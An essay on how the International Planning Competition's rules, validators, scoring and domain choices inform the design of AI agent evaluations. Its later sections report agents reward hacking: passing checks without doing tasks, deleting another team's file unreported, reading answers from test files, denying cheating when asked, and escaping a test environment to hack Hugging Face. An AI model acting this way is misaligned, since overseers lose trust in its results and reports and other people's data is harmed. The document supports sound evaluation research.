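# What AI planning competitions teach about designing evaluations of AI agents

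## What is a planning competition, and how does it resemble an agent evaluation?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, which are programs that work out which actions, in which order, lead from a given situation to a goal. The International Planning Competition (IPC) is a recurring contest for planners. Since 1998, its organisers have run the entrants' planners on a common set of problems and ranked the planners on how they performed. The organisers are mostly university researchers and change from one edition to the next. According to *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024), the contest is meant both to advance and evaluate planning methods and to coordinate the creation of new, hard test problems.

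An AI agent here means an AI model that acts over many steps. It runs commands, searches, edits files, and reads the results before choosing its next step. Anyone who tests such agents has to decide, among other things, which problems to set, whether to keep them secret, how much time to allow, and how to turn the results into a ranking. The organisers of the International Planning Competition (IPC) have faced these questions a dozen times. They changed their answers repeatedly and published what happened, so one can often trace how a rule affected the results and later research.

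### A planning problem

The oldest and simplest form of the subject is classical planning. The planner knows everything about the starting situation, each action happens as a single whole, and its outcome is certain. A classical planning problem has these parts:

- A finite set of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true.
- A starting state.
- A goal: a set of facts that must be true at the end. Facts outside the goal may turn out either way.
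- A set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen), effects (facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false) and a cost of zero or more.

Performing action *a* in a state *s* where all its preconditions are true produces the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(*a*) is the set it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when it is performed and the goal is true after the last action. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

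Gripper, a problem family from the 1998 competition, makes a convenient example. A robot with two grippers has to carry balls from one room to another. It can pick up a ball, move between the rooms and drop a ball. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the common input language that dates from the same competition, the first of these actions looks like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
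  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (robot-in ?r) (free ?g))
  :effect (and (carrying ?b ?g)
               (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free ?g))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders. A separate file supplies the objects that can fill them, together with the starting state and the goal:

```
(:objects ball1 ball2 - ball
          kitchen hall - room
          left right - gripper)
(:init (at ball1 kitchen) (at ball2 kitchen)
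       (robot-in kitchen) (free left) (free right))
(:goal (and (at ball1 hall) (at ball2 hall)))
```

Five facts are true at the start: the first ball, the second ball and the robot are each in the kitchen, and the left and right grippers are each free. The robot can therefore pick up the first ball with its left gripper, because the action's preconditions are that the ball and the robot are in the kitchen and the gripper is free. This action adds the fact that the left gripper carries the ball, and removes the facts that the ball is in the kitchen and that the left gripper is free. If the robot then picks up the second ball with its right gripper, moves to the hall and drops both balls, it reaches the goal in five actions. Carrying the balls one at a time also works but takes seven. If every action costs 1, the five-step plan is optimal, and the seven-step plan is valid but not optimal.

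With two balls there are only 28 possible states, and a program could check them all. With *n* balls there are 2 × (2ⁿ + *n*·2ⁿ + *n*(*n* − 1)·2ⁿ⁻²) states. For 20 balls that is about 243 million, although the shortest plan has just 59 actions, made up of repeated trips back and forth. Most research in classical planning concerns ways of finding such a plan while examining only a small fraction of the states.

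### Domains and instances

In the code above, the definitions of the facts and actions make up the domain, which all Gripper problems share. The list of balls, the starting state and the goal make up one instance. An organiser can produce any number of instances by adding balls or rooms, and many domains come with a generator, a small program that does this.

A few lines of code can solve Gripper without any search, even with a million balls, by repeatedly picking up two balls, carrying them across, putting them down and going back. But that code is useless for every other domain, so the main tracks of the IPC ask for domain-independent planners, which are programs that read a previously unseen domain file and solve its instances with no further help. The 2023 classical track used seven domains new to the competition, including a version of Rubik's Cube, a board game in which the maze changes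 between moves, and the real engineering problem of fitting a quantum algorithm onto the layout of a quantum chip. A planner that does reasonably well on all seven must contain some general method.

Planners must be domain-independent to enter the competition. For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected old competition planners to run them again. They left out the SGPlan family because its 2008 entry relied on knowledge of particular domains, which they confirmed by reading its source code.

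In the learning track, unlike the others, a system may study a domain beforehand and is then tested on unseen instances from that domain. Both kinds of track test generalisation, but the others test it on new domains rather than just new instances. Testers of AI agents face the same choice. They can set new tasks in a familiar software environment, which is like testing on new instances, or use an environment that the agent's developers have never seen, which is like testing on a new domain.

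### The editions since 1998

The official list of editions comes from ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, where the competition's results now appear. The list also includes smaller contests outside the main series, such as one in 2016 on recognising problems that have no solution. The right-hand column of the table below draws on a rerun by Lequen and colleagues, who ran 29 planners from ten editions on modern computers, using 42 domains from the contest's whole history up to 2018. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per instance. The column gives coverage, the number of instances solved within those limits.

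| Year | What was new | Best planner of that year in the 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | First edition; PDDL as common language; a few entrants | BlackBox, 42 |
| 2000 | First appearance of Fast Forward, a planner that stayed ahead until 2008 | Fast Forward, 537 |
| 2002 | Problems with numbers and durations, in PDDL 2.1 | SimPlanner, 241 |
| 2004 | Separate rankings for optimal and other planners; first probabilistic track (ten planners from seven teams) | Fast Diagonally Downward, 458 |
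| 2006 | PDDL3, with optional goals and constraints on the whole course of a plan | MIPS-XXL, 63 |
| 2008 | First learning track; a score for plan quality; entrants must disclose source code | LAMA, 644 |
| 2011 | A new language, RDDL, for the probabilistic track | LAMA (new version), 781 |
| 2014 | Agile track, for speed alone | Mercury, 819 |
| 2018 | Entrants submit planners in containers | Saarplan, 926 |
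| 2020 | Hierarchical planning only, for the first time | no classical track |
| 2023 | Five tracks, a record; first separate numeric track; 92 entries | Levitron, 953 |
| 2026 | First epistemic track; second numeric track | not in the rerun |

In probabilistic planning, the outcome of an action depends partly on chance. Numeric planning adds quantities, so a precondition can require a certain amount of fuel, for example. Hierarchical planning starts from expert knowledge about how large tasks break down into smaller ones. Epistemic planning deals with what several agents know and believe, including what they believe about one another.

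The right-hand column is a fair guide to progress only from 2008 on, because entrants did not have to disclose their code before then and some earlier planners have been lost. The 2006 figure is odd because it comes from MIPS-XXL, the only planner from that edition in the rerun. Since 2008, each classical edition has produced a planner that beat all earlier ones in total coverage, though some old planners still do best on individual domains. For example, System R, from 2000, solves all 30 instances of a 2008 domain on which almost no other planner solves more than 20.

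The number of entrants in a planning competition depends on how they are counted. Lequen and colleagues report more than 20 planners in recent editions of each classical track that does not require optimal plans. For 2023, Taitler and colleagues report 65 classical entries, 11 hierarchical, six numeric, six learning and four probabilistic. The 65 classical entries came from 23 teams and 24 code bases, because teams entered variants of a planner and most planners ran in several subtracks. There were 34 planners if each separate description that authors chose to write counts as one. Under the International Planning Competition's rules for the 2026 numeric tracks, a team may enter at most two configurations of a planner per track, and they must differ by more than minor parameter settings.

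The 2026 numeric and epistemic tracks both took place. ICAPS (2026) scheduled forty minutes for the competition's results on 1 July, at its conference in Dublin. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* (2026) names one of its researchers, Luigi Bonassi, among the organisers who built the numeric track's new test problems, evaluated the planners and presented the results there. Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, a group of planners that share a code base, competed in the optimal, satisficing and agile tracks. In the epistemic track, Halim Djerroud's planner DEPTH took second place, according to UVSQ's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026).

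The organisers of the International Epistemic Planning Competition first needed a common language for describing problems, just as the IPC began with one in 1998. Existing epistemic planners used their own formats, some of them undefined, so nobody could compare the planners properly. The organisers therefore wrote EPDDL and released a program to read it and a simple planner to build on. They ranked entrants first by the number of correct solutions, then by how many instances a planner could handle, then by time and memory use.

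### One run, from submission to score

Taitler and colleagues describe three subtracks in the 2023 classical track. In the optimal subtrack, planners must guarantee that their plan has the lowest possible cost. In the satisficing subtrack, they look for the lowest-cost plan they can find, with no guarantee. In the agile subtrack, they need only find some plan, as fast as possible.

A team registered by email, and the organisers opened a code repository for it. The team put its source code there, along with a recipe for building a container, which packages a program with all the software it depends on so that it behaves the same way on any machine. The organisers then built and ran the programs themselves.

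The organisers then ran several rounds of tests on a subset of the competition's instances. In 2018 they had spent much effort finding bugs in the planners themselves, but in 2023 they sent each team its results and left the team to check for faults in the planner or in how the organisers' scripts read its output. A team could then propose a correction. Because the teams had seen results on real competition instances, the organisers read each correction to make sure it fixed a fault and did not tune the planner to those instances.

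Then the organisers ran every planner on every instance of its subtrack, with 8 GiB of memory and a time limit of 30 minutes, or five minutes in the agile subtrack. They did this twice for each domain, once with the original PDDL and once with a version from which a tool had removed features that some planners could not read. They counted each planner's better result in each domain.

A plan is a list of actions, so a program called a validator can check it mechanically. The validator begins at the starting state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then tests whether the goal is true. For the two-ball Gripper plan, that means checking five actions and then the goal. The epistemic track's organisers gave entrants their validator in advance so that teams could debug their planners with it.

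A planner earned between 0 and 1 point on each instance. Depending on the subtrack, it earned points for finding a provably optimal plan, finding a low-cost plan or finding a plan quickly. Its score was the sum of these points. All domains had the same number of instances, so each domain counted equally. Afterwards the organisers published the domains, instances and planners' code, and the entrants added analyses of how their planners had done.

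### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model acts over many steps in an environment and a person or a program grades its conduct or its result. Six parts define it: the model, the scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that let the model act), the environment, the task, the budget and the grader.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a test in which all six are easy to pick out. The models are Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at a low reasoning setting. Each gets a user's request, a catalogue of options and a specification of what the plan must satisfy. The model can look things up in the catalogue, check a draft plan against the rules and submit it, but it cannot go back to the user with a question. It may make 50 calls and five submissions within 30 minutes. The first submission that is legal and meets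 the specification counts as its plan, and a fixed rule then scores how useful that plan is and whether the user would accept it. Side by side with the competition, the parts line up like this:

| Part | Catalogue test | 2023 classical track |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-6 Luna | The planner's search methods |
| Scaffold | Code for looking up options, checking drafts and submitting | The rest of the planner: reading and simplifying the input, sharing out time among methods |
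| Environment | The catalogue and its rules | The domain |
| Task | One request with its specification | One instance |
| Budget | 50 calls, five submissions, 30 minutes | 30 or 5 minutes, 8 GiB of memory |
| Grader | A rule for usefulness and acceptance | A check of the plan and a scoring formula |

The lower four rows match well. The first two match less closely, because a planner is entered and scored as one program. In agent evaluations, the model and the scaffold often come from different people, and readers usually want to know about the model. The scaffold can make a large difference to the score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goal the agent must discover for itself. It did so only with a special test set-up that included a provider adapter, so the score measures the model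 and the set-up together.

Planning competitions face this difficulty with portfolios, which are planners that divide their time among several component planners or pick one to suit the instance. At least 25 of the 65 classical entries in 2023 were portfolios, according to their authors. Critics object that a portfolio of A and B can beat A even when most of its success comes from A, and that a portfolio's success is harder to learn from. Taitler and colleagues allowed portfolios anyway, because many ordinary planners also combine several methods and any formal definition would have rewarded people for designing around it. Much the same is true of scaffolds, and I would not expect a clearer dividing line there.

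One response is to admit that the test compares whole systems and to hold everything else equal. *MemPlan* (2026) does this for agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated world described in text. The agents have the same goals, permitted commands, budget per episode and stopping rules. One rival, PDDLEGO+, had originally received detailed error messages that the others did not, so the experimenters ran it on 134 episodes both with and without those messages. They still describe the results as comparisons between systems, since the agents differ in how they use language models, memory and planning software.

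Some agent evaluations are themselves competitions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest for AI agents with separate tracks for planning a task and for executing it. Unlike IPC entrants, teams could submit repeatedly, and one team made 31 submissions to the planning track and five to the execution track. The middle half of some teams' planning scores spanned as much as 27 points, compared with less than 10 for most execution entries. The organisers took this as a sign that teams were trying out strategies and refining them. Under such rules, a final score partly measures how well a team used the feedback, whereas an IPC entrant gets a few test runs and may correct only faults.

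### Capability and safety

A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, while a safety evaluation examines what it does and what harm it could do. For example, an agent with access to a company's email and calendars might be asked to arrange a meeting. A capability grader checks that the meeting is in the calendar at a time when everyone can come. A safety grader checks the steps the agent took, so two runs that book the same meeting for the same time can deserve opposite safety grades. In one of them, the agent may have deleted someone's other appointment to make room, forwarded a confidential message, or obeyed an instruction that a stranger had planted in an incoming email.

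Agent evaluations overlap with planning competitions when they test what harm an agent could do, because both then look for best performance. To find out whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers tell it to try on a network built for the purpose. They want its best effort because a person who meant harm would want that too. Bringing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. In the International Planning Competition (IPC), the entrants do this themselves, since they want to win and know their own planners. A tester who builds the scaffold for somebody else's model has to do that work, and a poor result may be due only to a poor scaffold.

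Tests of capability and tests of conduct also differ in what a single result shows. One success shows that an agent can do a task, while a failure leaves open whether more time or better tools would have helped. In a test of conduct, one bad run shows that the misbehaviour occurs, but clean runs only limit how often it might occur. If runs are independent, 300 clean runs in a row rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, which is weak assurance for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

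By this division, the IPC is almost entirely a capability evaluation. The grader checks whether the plan works, the total cost of its actions and how long the planner took to find it. An action in PDDL has exactly the effects in its definition, so nothing can go wrong unless the domain's author wrote it in. For example, the drop action in Gripper only puts the ball in the room and frees the gripper, so it can't injure anyone.

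PDDL can still express some rules of conduct. The constraints introduced in PDDL3 in 2006 apply to every state a plan passes through, so an organiser could forbid the robot from ever being in the hall with both grippers full. The five-step plan would then be invalid, and the seven-step plan would be the best available. A validator could check this rule as easily as it checks the goal, but only if someone had thought to include the rule when writing the problem.

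## What did a common language and automatic checking make possible, and what did they leave out?

Before 1998, planners read problems in different formats. Comparing two planners often meant translating the problems by hand, and a bad result could come from a translation error as easily as from a weakness in the planner. Few researchers made such comparisons. Most showed that their planner could solve some well-known puzzle, usually one about stacking blocks.

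PDDL let the organisers of the first competition, in 1998, give the same files to all five entrants. Other researchers soon used the published problems to compare planners too. Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, reviewed the papers from the conference that hosted the second competition, in 2000. All twelve papers that proposed improvements to classical planning relied heavily on comparisons over shared problems. Eight of them compared their planner with 1998 entrants, which was possible because every 1998 team had put its code online.

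### Replaying a plan

A common language also defines what counts as a working plan, and a validator needs that definition to check one. Suppose a planner returns this plan for the two-ball Gripper problem: pick up the first ball with the left gripper, pick up the second ball with the left gripper, move to the hall, drop both. The validator starts from the five facts true at the start. The first action's preconditions hold, so the validator applies its effects, and the left gripper is no longer free. The second action needs a free left gripper, so the validator rejects the plan at step two. The check doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, and the amount of checking grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of possible states.

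Howe and Dahlman ran 13 versions of seven planners and took each planner's report of success at face value. When they later examined some of the output, they found that some of the reported solutions did not work. They could not check all the output because the planners wrote their plans in different formats, and the checker from the 1998 competition could not read them all. PDDL had standardised only the planners' input. Howe and Dahlman thought the errors did little harm to their conclusions, since they were not declaring a winner, but they recommended a standard output format.

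Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that planning algorithms have historically been sound, meaning that any plan they return is correct. The paper still recommends validating the plans, because programs contain bugs. A language model that writes plans has no such guarantee, so its plans always need checking.

The organisers of the 2002 competition had an automatic validator, VAL. Entrants produced over 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that VAL was also vital to competitors while they built their planners, because it showed them what the language's formal definitions meant in practice. Organisers can share a sound validator with little worry, since only a valid plan can satisfy it, but sharing a grader that has gaps shows people where those gaps are.

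A validator can quickly confirm that a classical plan works, but confirming that no better plan exists is as hard as planning. An organiser can refute a planner's claim of optimality if somebody finds a better plan, and otherwise has to trust the algorithm. Katz and colleagues note that in hierarchical planning, even checking that a plan is a solution is computationally hard.

The checker can be wrong too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL's code contains many speed optimisations, which sometimes make it hard to tell whether the program follows PDDL's intended meaning. PDDL is also ambiguous in places, so two careful programmers could write validators that disagree. Some researchers have responded by using a theorem prover to build validators and prove that they match a formal definition of the language.

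### What the language could not express

Organisers could test planners only on problems that PDDL could describe. One domain in the 2000 competition came from a real elevator-control application but was drastically simplified, for example by removing the arithmetic. PDDL2.1 added numbers and durations in 2002, and problems with chance outcomes needed further languages.

Each extension to the language made more work for entrants. In *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, Long and Fox (2003), who organised the 2002 competition, count 17 planners in 2000 and 14 in 2002. They attribute the drop partly to the extensive changes to the language. To make the changes easier to handle, they offered most domains at four levels, from problems stated in plain facts to problems with actions whose duration depends on the objects involved, and let teams choose which levels to enter.

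A feature the language can only approximate may do more harm than one it lacks, because a validator can then approve a plan that would fail in reality. Howey and Long give the example of a generator that must run for 100 time units. It starts with a full tank of 60 units of fuel and burns one unit per time unit. While it runs, an operator can top it up from two spare tanks of 25 units each. If the operator starts emptying the first spare tank less than 6.25 time units into the run, the generator's tank overflows.

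Suppose the language allows effects only at the start or end of an action. If the domain's author records all the fuel consumption at the start, the model shows room for a spare tank at once, although the real generator is still full. If the author records it at the end, the model doesn't allow refuelling until it is too late. The validator would correctly check a plan against either model but miss the modelling error, because it has no access to the real generator. To avoid such modelling errors, Howey and Long extended VAL to handle continuous change.

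### The same problem in different words

A planner can get different results from two PDDL files that describe the same problem. Howe and Dahlman tested this on problems from the 2000 competition. They randomly reordered the preconditions inside each action and the actions inside each domain file, which doesn't change the problem. Ten reorderings of each problem gave them 4,510 problems, a total consistent with 410 originals plus ten variants of each. They then counted, for each planner, the problems it solved in some versions but not others.

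All 13 planners had some mixed results. The three most sensitive had them on about 40% of the 410 problems, the two least sensitive on 3 to 4%, and the median planner on 11%. This is probably because a planner with two equally promising actions often tries the one it read first, and an unlucky early choice can use up all its time. Some of the sensitive planners used a method called Graphplan, which in theory should depend less on such details.

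A tester of AI agents can easily run the same experiment by rewording the instructions or reordering the list of tools. The tester also has to run the original wording several times, because a language model's behaviour can vary between runs of the same task. Without those repeats, the tester could mistake chance variation for sensitivity to wording.

The 2023 competition produced a more extreme case with Slitherlink, a pencil puzzle in which the solver draws a single closed loop on a grid. Its PDDL version contained negative goals, which require that some fact be false at the end. Taitler and colleagues report that very few planners solved any Slitherlink instance as written, but that planners did much better after the organisers' tool compiled away the negative goals.

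The standard way to do this is to replace the negated fact with a new fact that means the same thing. In Gripper, the goal "the first ball is not in the kitchen" would become "the first ball is absent from the kitchen". Every action that removes the ball from the kitchen would also make the new fact true, and every action that puts it there would make the new fact false. The same plans work as before. Someone who saw only the results on the original files might have concluded that planners were bad at this kind of puzzle, but the main problem for many of them was handling one feature of the language.

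The organisers counted the better of the two results, which protected planners from this penalty. They could not do the same for Rubik's Cube, which relied on conditional effects. These effects happen only if some further fact is true at the time, and compiling them away would have made the problems far too large. Half of the 22 optimal planners supported conditional effects poorly or not at all. The planner in fifth place solved 65 instances overall but none in Rubik's Cube, where each of the four planners above it solved ten. It would have placed second if it had also solved ten there.

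Labels can also overstate what a problem requires. PDDL files list the language features that a planner needs. In Howe and Dahlman's study, one planner that could not handle conditional effects solved 138 problems whose files listed them, because the files declared a large bundle of features and the problems used only the basic ones. Agent benchmarks that label tasks by the skill they supposedly require, such as long-term planning, can have the same flaw, so it is worth checking whether an agent without that skill can pass.

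### Rules for the whole course of a plan

Until 2006, a competition plan met its goal if the goal was true in the last state. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) changed the definition so that the goal applies to the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. A problem's author can require a condition to hold always, at some point, at most once, within a time limit, or before another condition. For example, a fragile block must never have anything on top of it. A domain's author can also impose such rules on every instance. Gerevini and Long were thinking of "safety conditions" and operating procedures, which a plan could physically break but must respect.

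Suppose a program has to replace an old database with a new one on a disk that has room for only one. It can delete the old database, write the new one once the disk is free, copy the old one to a spare disk, and erase the spare disk. The goal is to have the new database on the main disk and nothing on the spare. The author adds a rule that at least one database must exist at all times:

```
(:constraints
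  (always (or (old-on-disk) (new-on-disk) (old-on-spare))))
```

Two plans reach the goal:

| Step | Short plan | What exists afterwards | Long plan | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | old | – | old |
| 1 | Delete old | nothing | Copy old to spare | old, spare copy |
| 2 | Write new | new | Delete old | spare copy |
| 3 | – | – | Write new | new, spare copy |
| 4 | – | – | Erase spare | new |

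Both plans end in the same state. A grader that checks only the final state passes both, and if shorter plans score higher, it gives the better score to the one that briefly leaves no database. With the constraint in place, the validator rejects the short plan after its first action. The constraint matters because the PDDL model leaves out the possibility that writing the new database fails, which could happen on a real computer.

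PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may break, but doing so adds a penalty to its score. If each action adds 1 to the score and lower scores are better, the long plan scores 4 and the short plan scores 2 plus the penalty. The short plan wins if the penalty is 1, and the long plan wins if it is 3. Gerevini and Long concede that it can be hard to find weights that reliably put a constraint ahead of the other parts of the score. Their scheme also penalizes a broken constraint only once, however long it stays broken, so a plan that leaves the disk empty for a second gets the same penalty as one that leaves it empty for a day.

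The constraints refer to states, not actions. To forbid using an administrator's password, the author has to add a fact that becomes true when somebody uses the password, and forbid that fact. Constraints never came into wide use. Planning.wiki, a reference site, rates planner support for them as medium and their usage as low.

PDDL3 is the closest precedent in the competitions for grading the conduct of AI agents. Its method carries over to any test that records every relevant change of state, such as each write to a database or each change of a file's permissions. The tester writes the rules before the run, and a program checks the whole record against them.

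### How graders of agents go wrong

Coding tasks usually come with unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Passing them shows that the code works on those inputs. When an agent changes records, say by rebooking a flight, the grader can compare the final database with the expected one. Testers often ask another language model to judge free-text answers.

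All of these can pass an agent that has not done the task. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. It covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), whether a passing grade means the agent succeeded (outcome validity), and whether the benchmark's developers report its known weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

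One of their cases is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests. Some customers ask for things the company's rules forbid, and in those cases the database should end up unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A PDDL validator likewise accepts an empty plan if the goal is already true at the start. This rarely matters in planning, because organisers set goals that are still to be reached. In customer service, however, a refusal is often the right answer, and checking only the database can't distinguish a refusal from no reply.

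Zhu and colleagues also found that the unit tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, accepted some incorrect fixes. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, a model judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as a journey's duration when the right answer was 63 minutes. Model judges are useful because they can accept a right answer however it is worded. But this flexibility also leads them to accept some wrong answers, and nobody can work out in advance which ones, whereas a validator's rules make this possible.

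### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Bad graders were a smaller problem for planners than they are for agents, because a planner had little chance to exploit them. A planner outputs a list of actions, and the validator replays them in its own copy of the world, where only the actions in the domain file exist. An agent acts in a live computer system, where it can take many actions the tester didn't anticipate, including some that let it reach the answers or the grader.

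Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 toिreport the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst result as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It would have passed a check of free disk space, even though it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

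Cheating can change how models rank by capability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, each with three different prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. To pass an exercise, the agent had to submit a secret string as proof that it had broken in. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and some had read the string from the test's own files. The grader correctly established that these agents had the string, but this did not show that they could break in, which is what the exercises were meant to test.

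In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

What testers tell agents also affects how often they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Kouremetis instead forbade cheating, with explicit consequences in the strictest version of the prompt. The cheating rate in that study fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

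Asking an agent afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Howe and Dahlman's planners made false reports by mistake, but an agent may also make them to hide what it did, which gives testers even more reason to check the work itself.

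### When no sound validator exists

A grader is sound if it never passes a failure. Testers can build one when they can state success precisely, when the grader can see everything that success depends on, and when the agent can't alter the grader or its evidence. Many tasks meet these conditions only in part:

| Task | What a program can check reliably | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in PDDL | Preconditions, goal, PDDL3 constraints | Whether the model fits the world |
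| Mathematical proof in a formal language | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Computer program | Its output on the tested inputs | Its output on all other inputs |
| Change to a database | The final records and each logged change | Whether the agent told the customer the truth |
| Hacking exercise | Whether the agent has the secret string | How it got the string |
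| Research summary or advice | Length, format, whether quotations are genuine | Whether it is correct and useful |

Katz and colleagues advise planning researchers who face a vague problem to look for a well-defined version of it. Agent testers can often do the same, for instance by asking for a bookable itinerary instead of travel advice. This makes grading reliable, but the test no longer covers whatever the precise version leaves out, just as the 2000 competition dropped arithmetic from its elevator problems.

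When an agent's output is a file or a program, the tester can move it out of the agent's reach and grade it in a clean copy of the environment, much as a validator replays a plan. This stops agents from tampering with the grader, but not from looking up the answer. Before running any real agent, the tester can also check that the grader fails an agent that does nothing, one that claims success without acting, and one that hands in a plausible wrong answer. If any of them passes, the grader needs to be fixed.

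Cheating is easier to detect when the tester knows where to look. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants shortcuts in a set of command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The method reliably detects the use of planted shortcuts, but an agent that avoids them may still find others.

Checking everything else requires reading what the agent did. The AI Security Institute uses a language model to review each full run, including the agent's reasoning, and compared its verdicts with cases of cheating people had identified by hand. NIST, the US standards agency, searches transcripts with a similar tool and has people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reports. Human confirmation removes false alarms but does not find cases the tool missed, and both organisations warn that their tools may miss some. A published cheating rate of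 this kind is therefore best read as a minimum, and the pass rate after removing detected cheats as a maximum for honest success under that grader.

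## How did the choice of test domains steer research?

PDDL can describe any number of domains, but a competition has time for only a few, and other researchers then reuse those few for years. Howe and Dahlman found that of the twelve classical planning papers at the 2000 conference, eleven used Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, seven used block stacking and five used Gripper. Anyone who wanted to publish a new planner therefore had good reason to make it perform well on Logistics.

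### Invented domains and real applications

Most early domains were inventions. An author pictured a setting, such as a delivery company, and wrote a few facts and actions to match it. The organisers of the 2004 competition tried to start from real applications instead. They contacted people who worked on practical problems, and then simplified the problems until planners could attempt them. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, describe what they gave up:

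| Domain | Real task | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Guide aircraft on the ground without collisions | Taxiways consist of separate segments; total travel time no longer counts |
| Pipesworld | Move oil products through a pipeline network | Liquid comes in indivisible batches; goals name particular batches |
| PSR | Restore power after a fault | The planner knows the exact state of the network; switches never fail; no costs or capacity limits |
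| UMTS | Start several applications on a mobile phone | Durations are fixed and merely plausible, whatever the network traffic |
| Promela | Find states in which communicating programs block one another | Two textbook puzzles stand in for real software |

The Airport domain stayed closest to its original application. A researcher who had written a simulator of real airports let the organisers use it, and they generated instances from simulated traffic at Munich. Frankfurt and Zurich were too large. The aim at a real airport is a low total travel time, but PDDL had no convenient way to measure how long an aircraft waits, so the organisers made the objective to minimise the arrival time of the last aircraft. This made little difference in practice, since only one of the 19 entrants could handle a custom measure of plan quality.

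Pipesworld lost much more detail in simplification. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that it resembles a complicated toy example more than software that could control a pipeline. But it kept the unusual feature that pumping a batch into one end of a pipe pushes a different batch out of the other end, so a single action moves everything in the pipe. The organisers knew of no other transport domain that worked this way. They thought a domain simplified from an application was more likely to contain such structure than an invented one, and could later be made more realistic by restoring what had been left out.

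Another obstacle was that 11 of the 19 planners could handle only the simplest form of PDDL or slight extensions of it. Earlier organisers had deleted the constraints that such planners could not handle. In the simplest version of the 2000 elevator domain, for example, the planner could decide whether a waiting passenger got in. The 2004 organisers instead translated many constraints into the simple form, which kept all of Airport's safety rules. Some translations made plans much longer and planners did much worse on them, so the organisers treated these translations as separate versions of the domain.

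Realism also limited variety, since few developers had a suitable application and were willing to share it. The organisers considered adding domains such as Rubik's Cube, chosen purely for their different structures. They decided against it because the event was already very large and the applications seemed varied enough, and Rubik's Cube did not appear until 2023.

### Domains that changed planners

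People find Gripper easy because they see that the balls are interchangeable. A conventional planner treats each ball as a separate object, so after examining what happens if the robot takes ball 1 first, it may repeat the analysis for ball 2. The robot can move twenty balls in more than two quintillion orders.

In *The Detection and Exploitation of Symmetry in Planning Problems*, Fox and Long (1999) described how their planner STAN grouped interchangeable objects. If a choice failed for one ball, STAN did not try it for the others in the group. This let STAN solve Gripper about ten times faster, but the time still grew exponentially with the number of balls. STAN formed its groups from the starting state, so it missed that balls already carried to the second room were interchangeable again. *Extending the Exploitation of Symmetries in Planning* (Fox and Long, 2002) fixed this by regrouping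 objects during the search.

Most other work on speeding up planners concerned heuristics, which estimate the remaining cost to help a planner decide which states to examine first. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, showed that better heuristics would not be enough in domains like Gripper. A\*, the standard search method for optimal plans, must examine exponentially many states there even if the estimate is off by at most a small constant.

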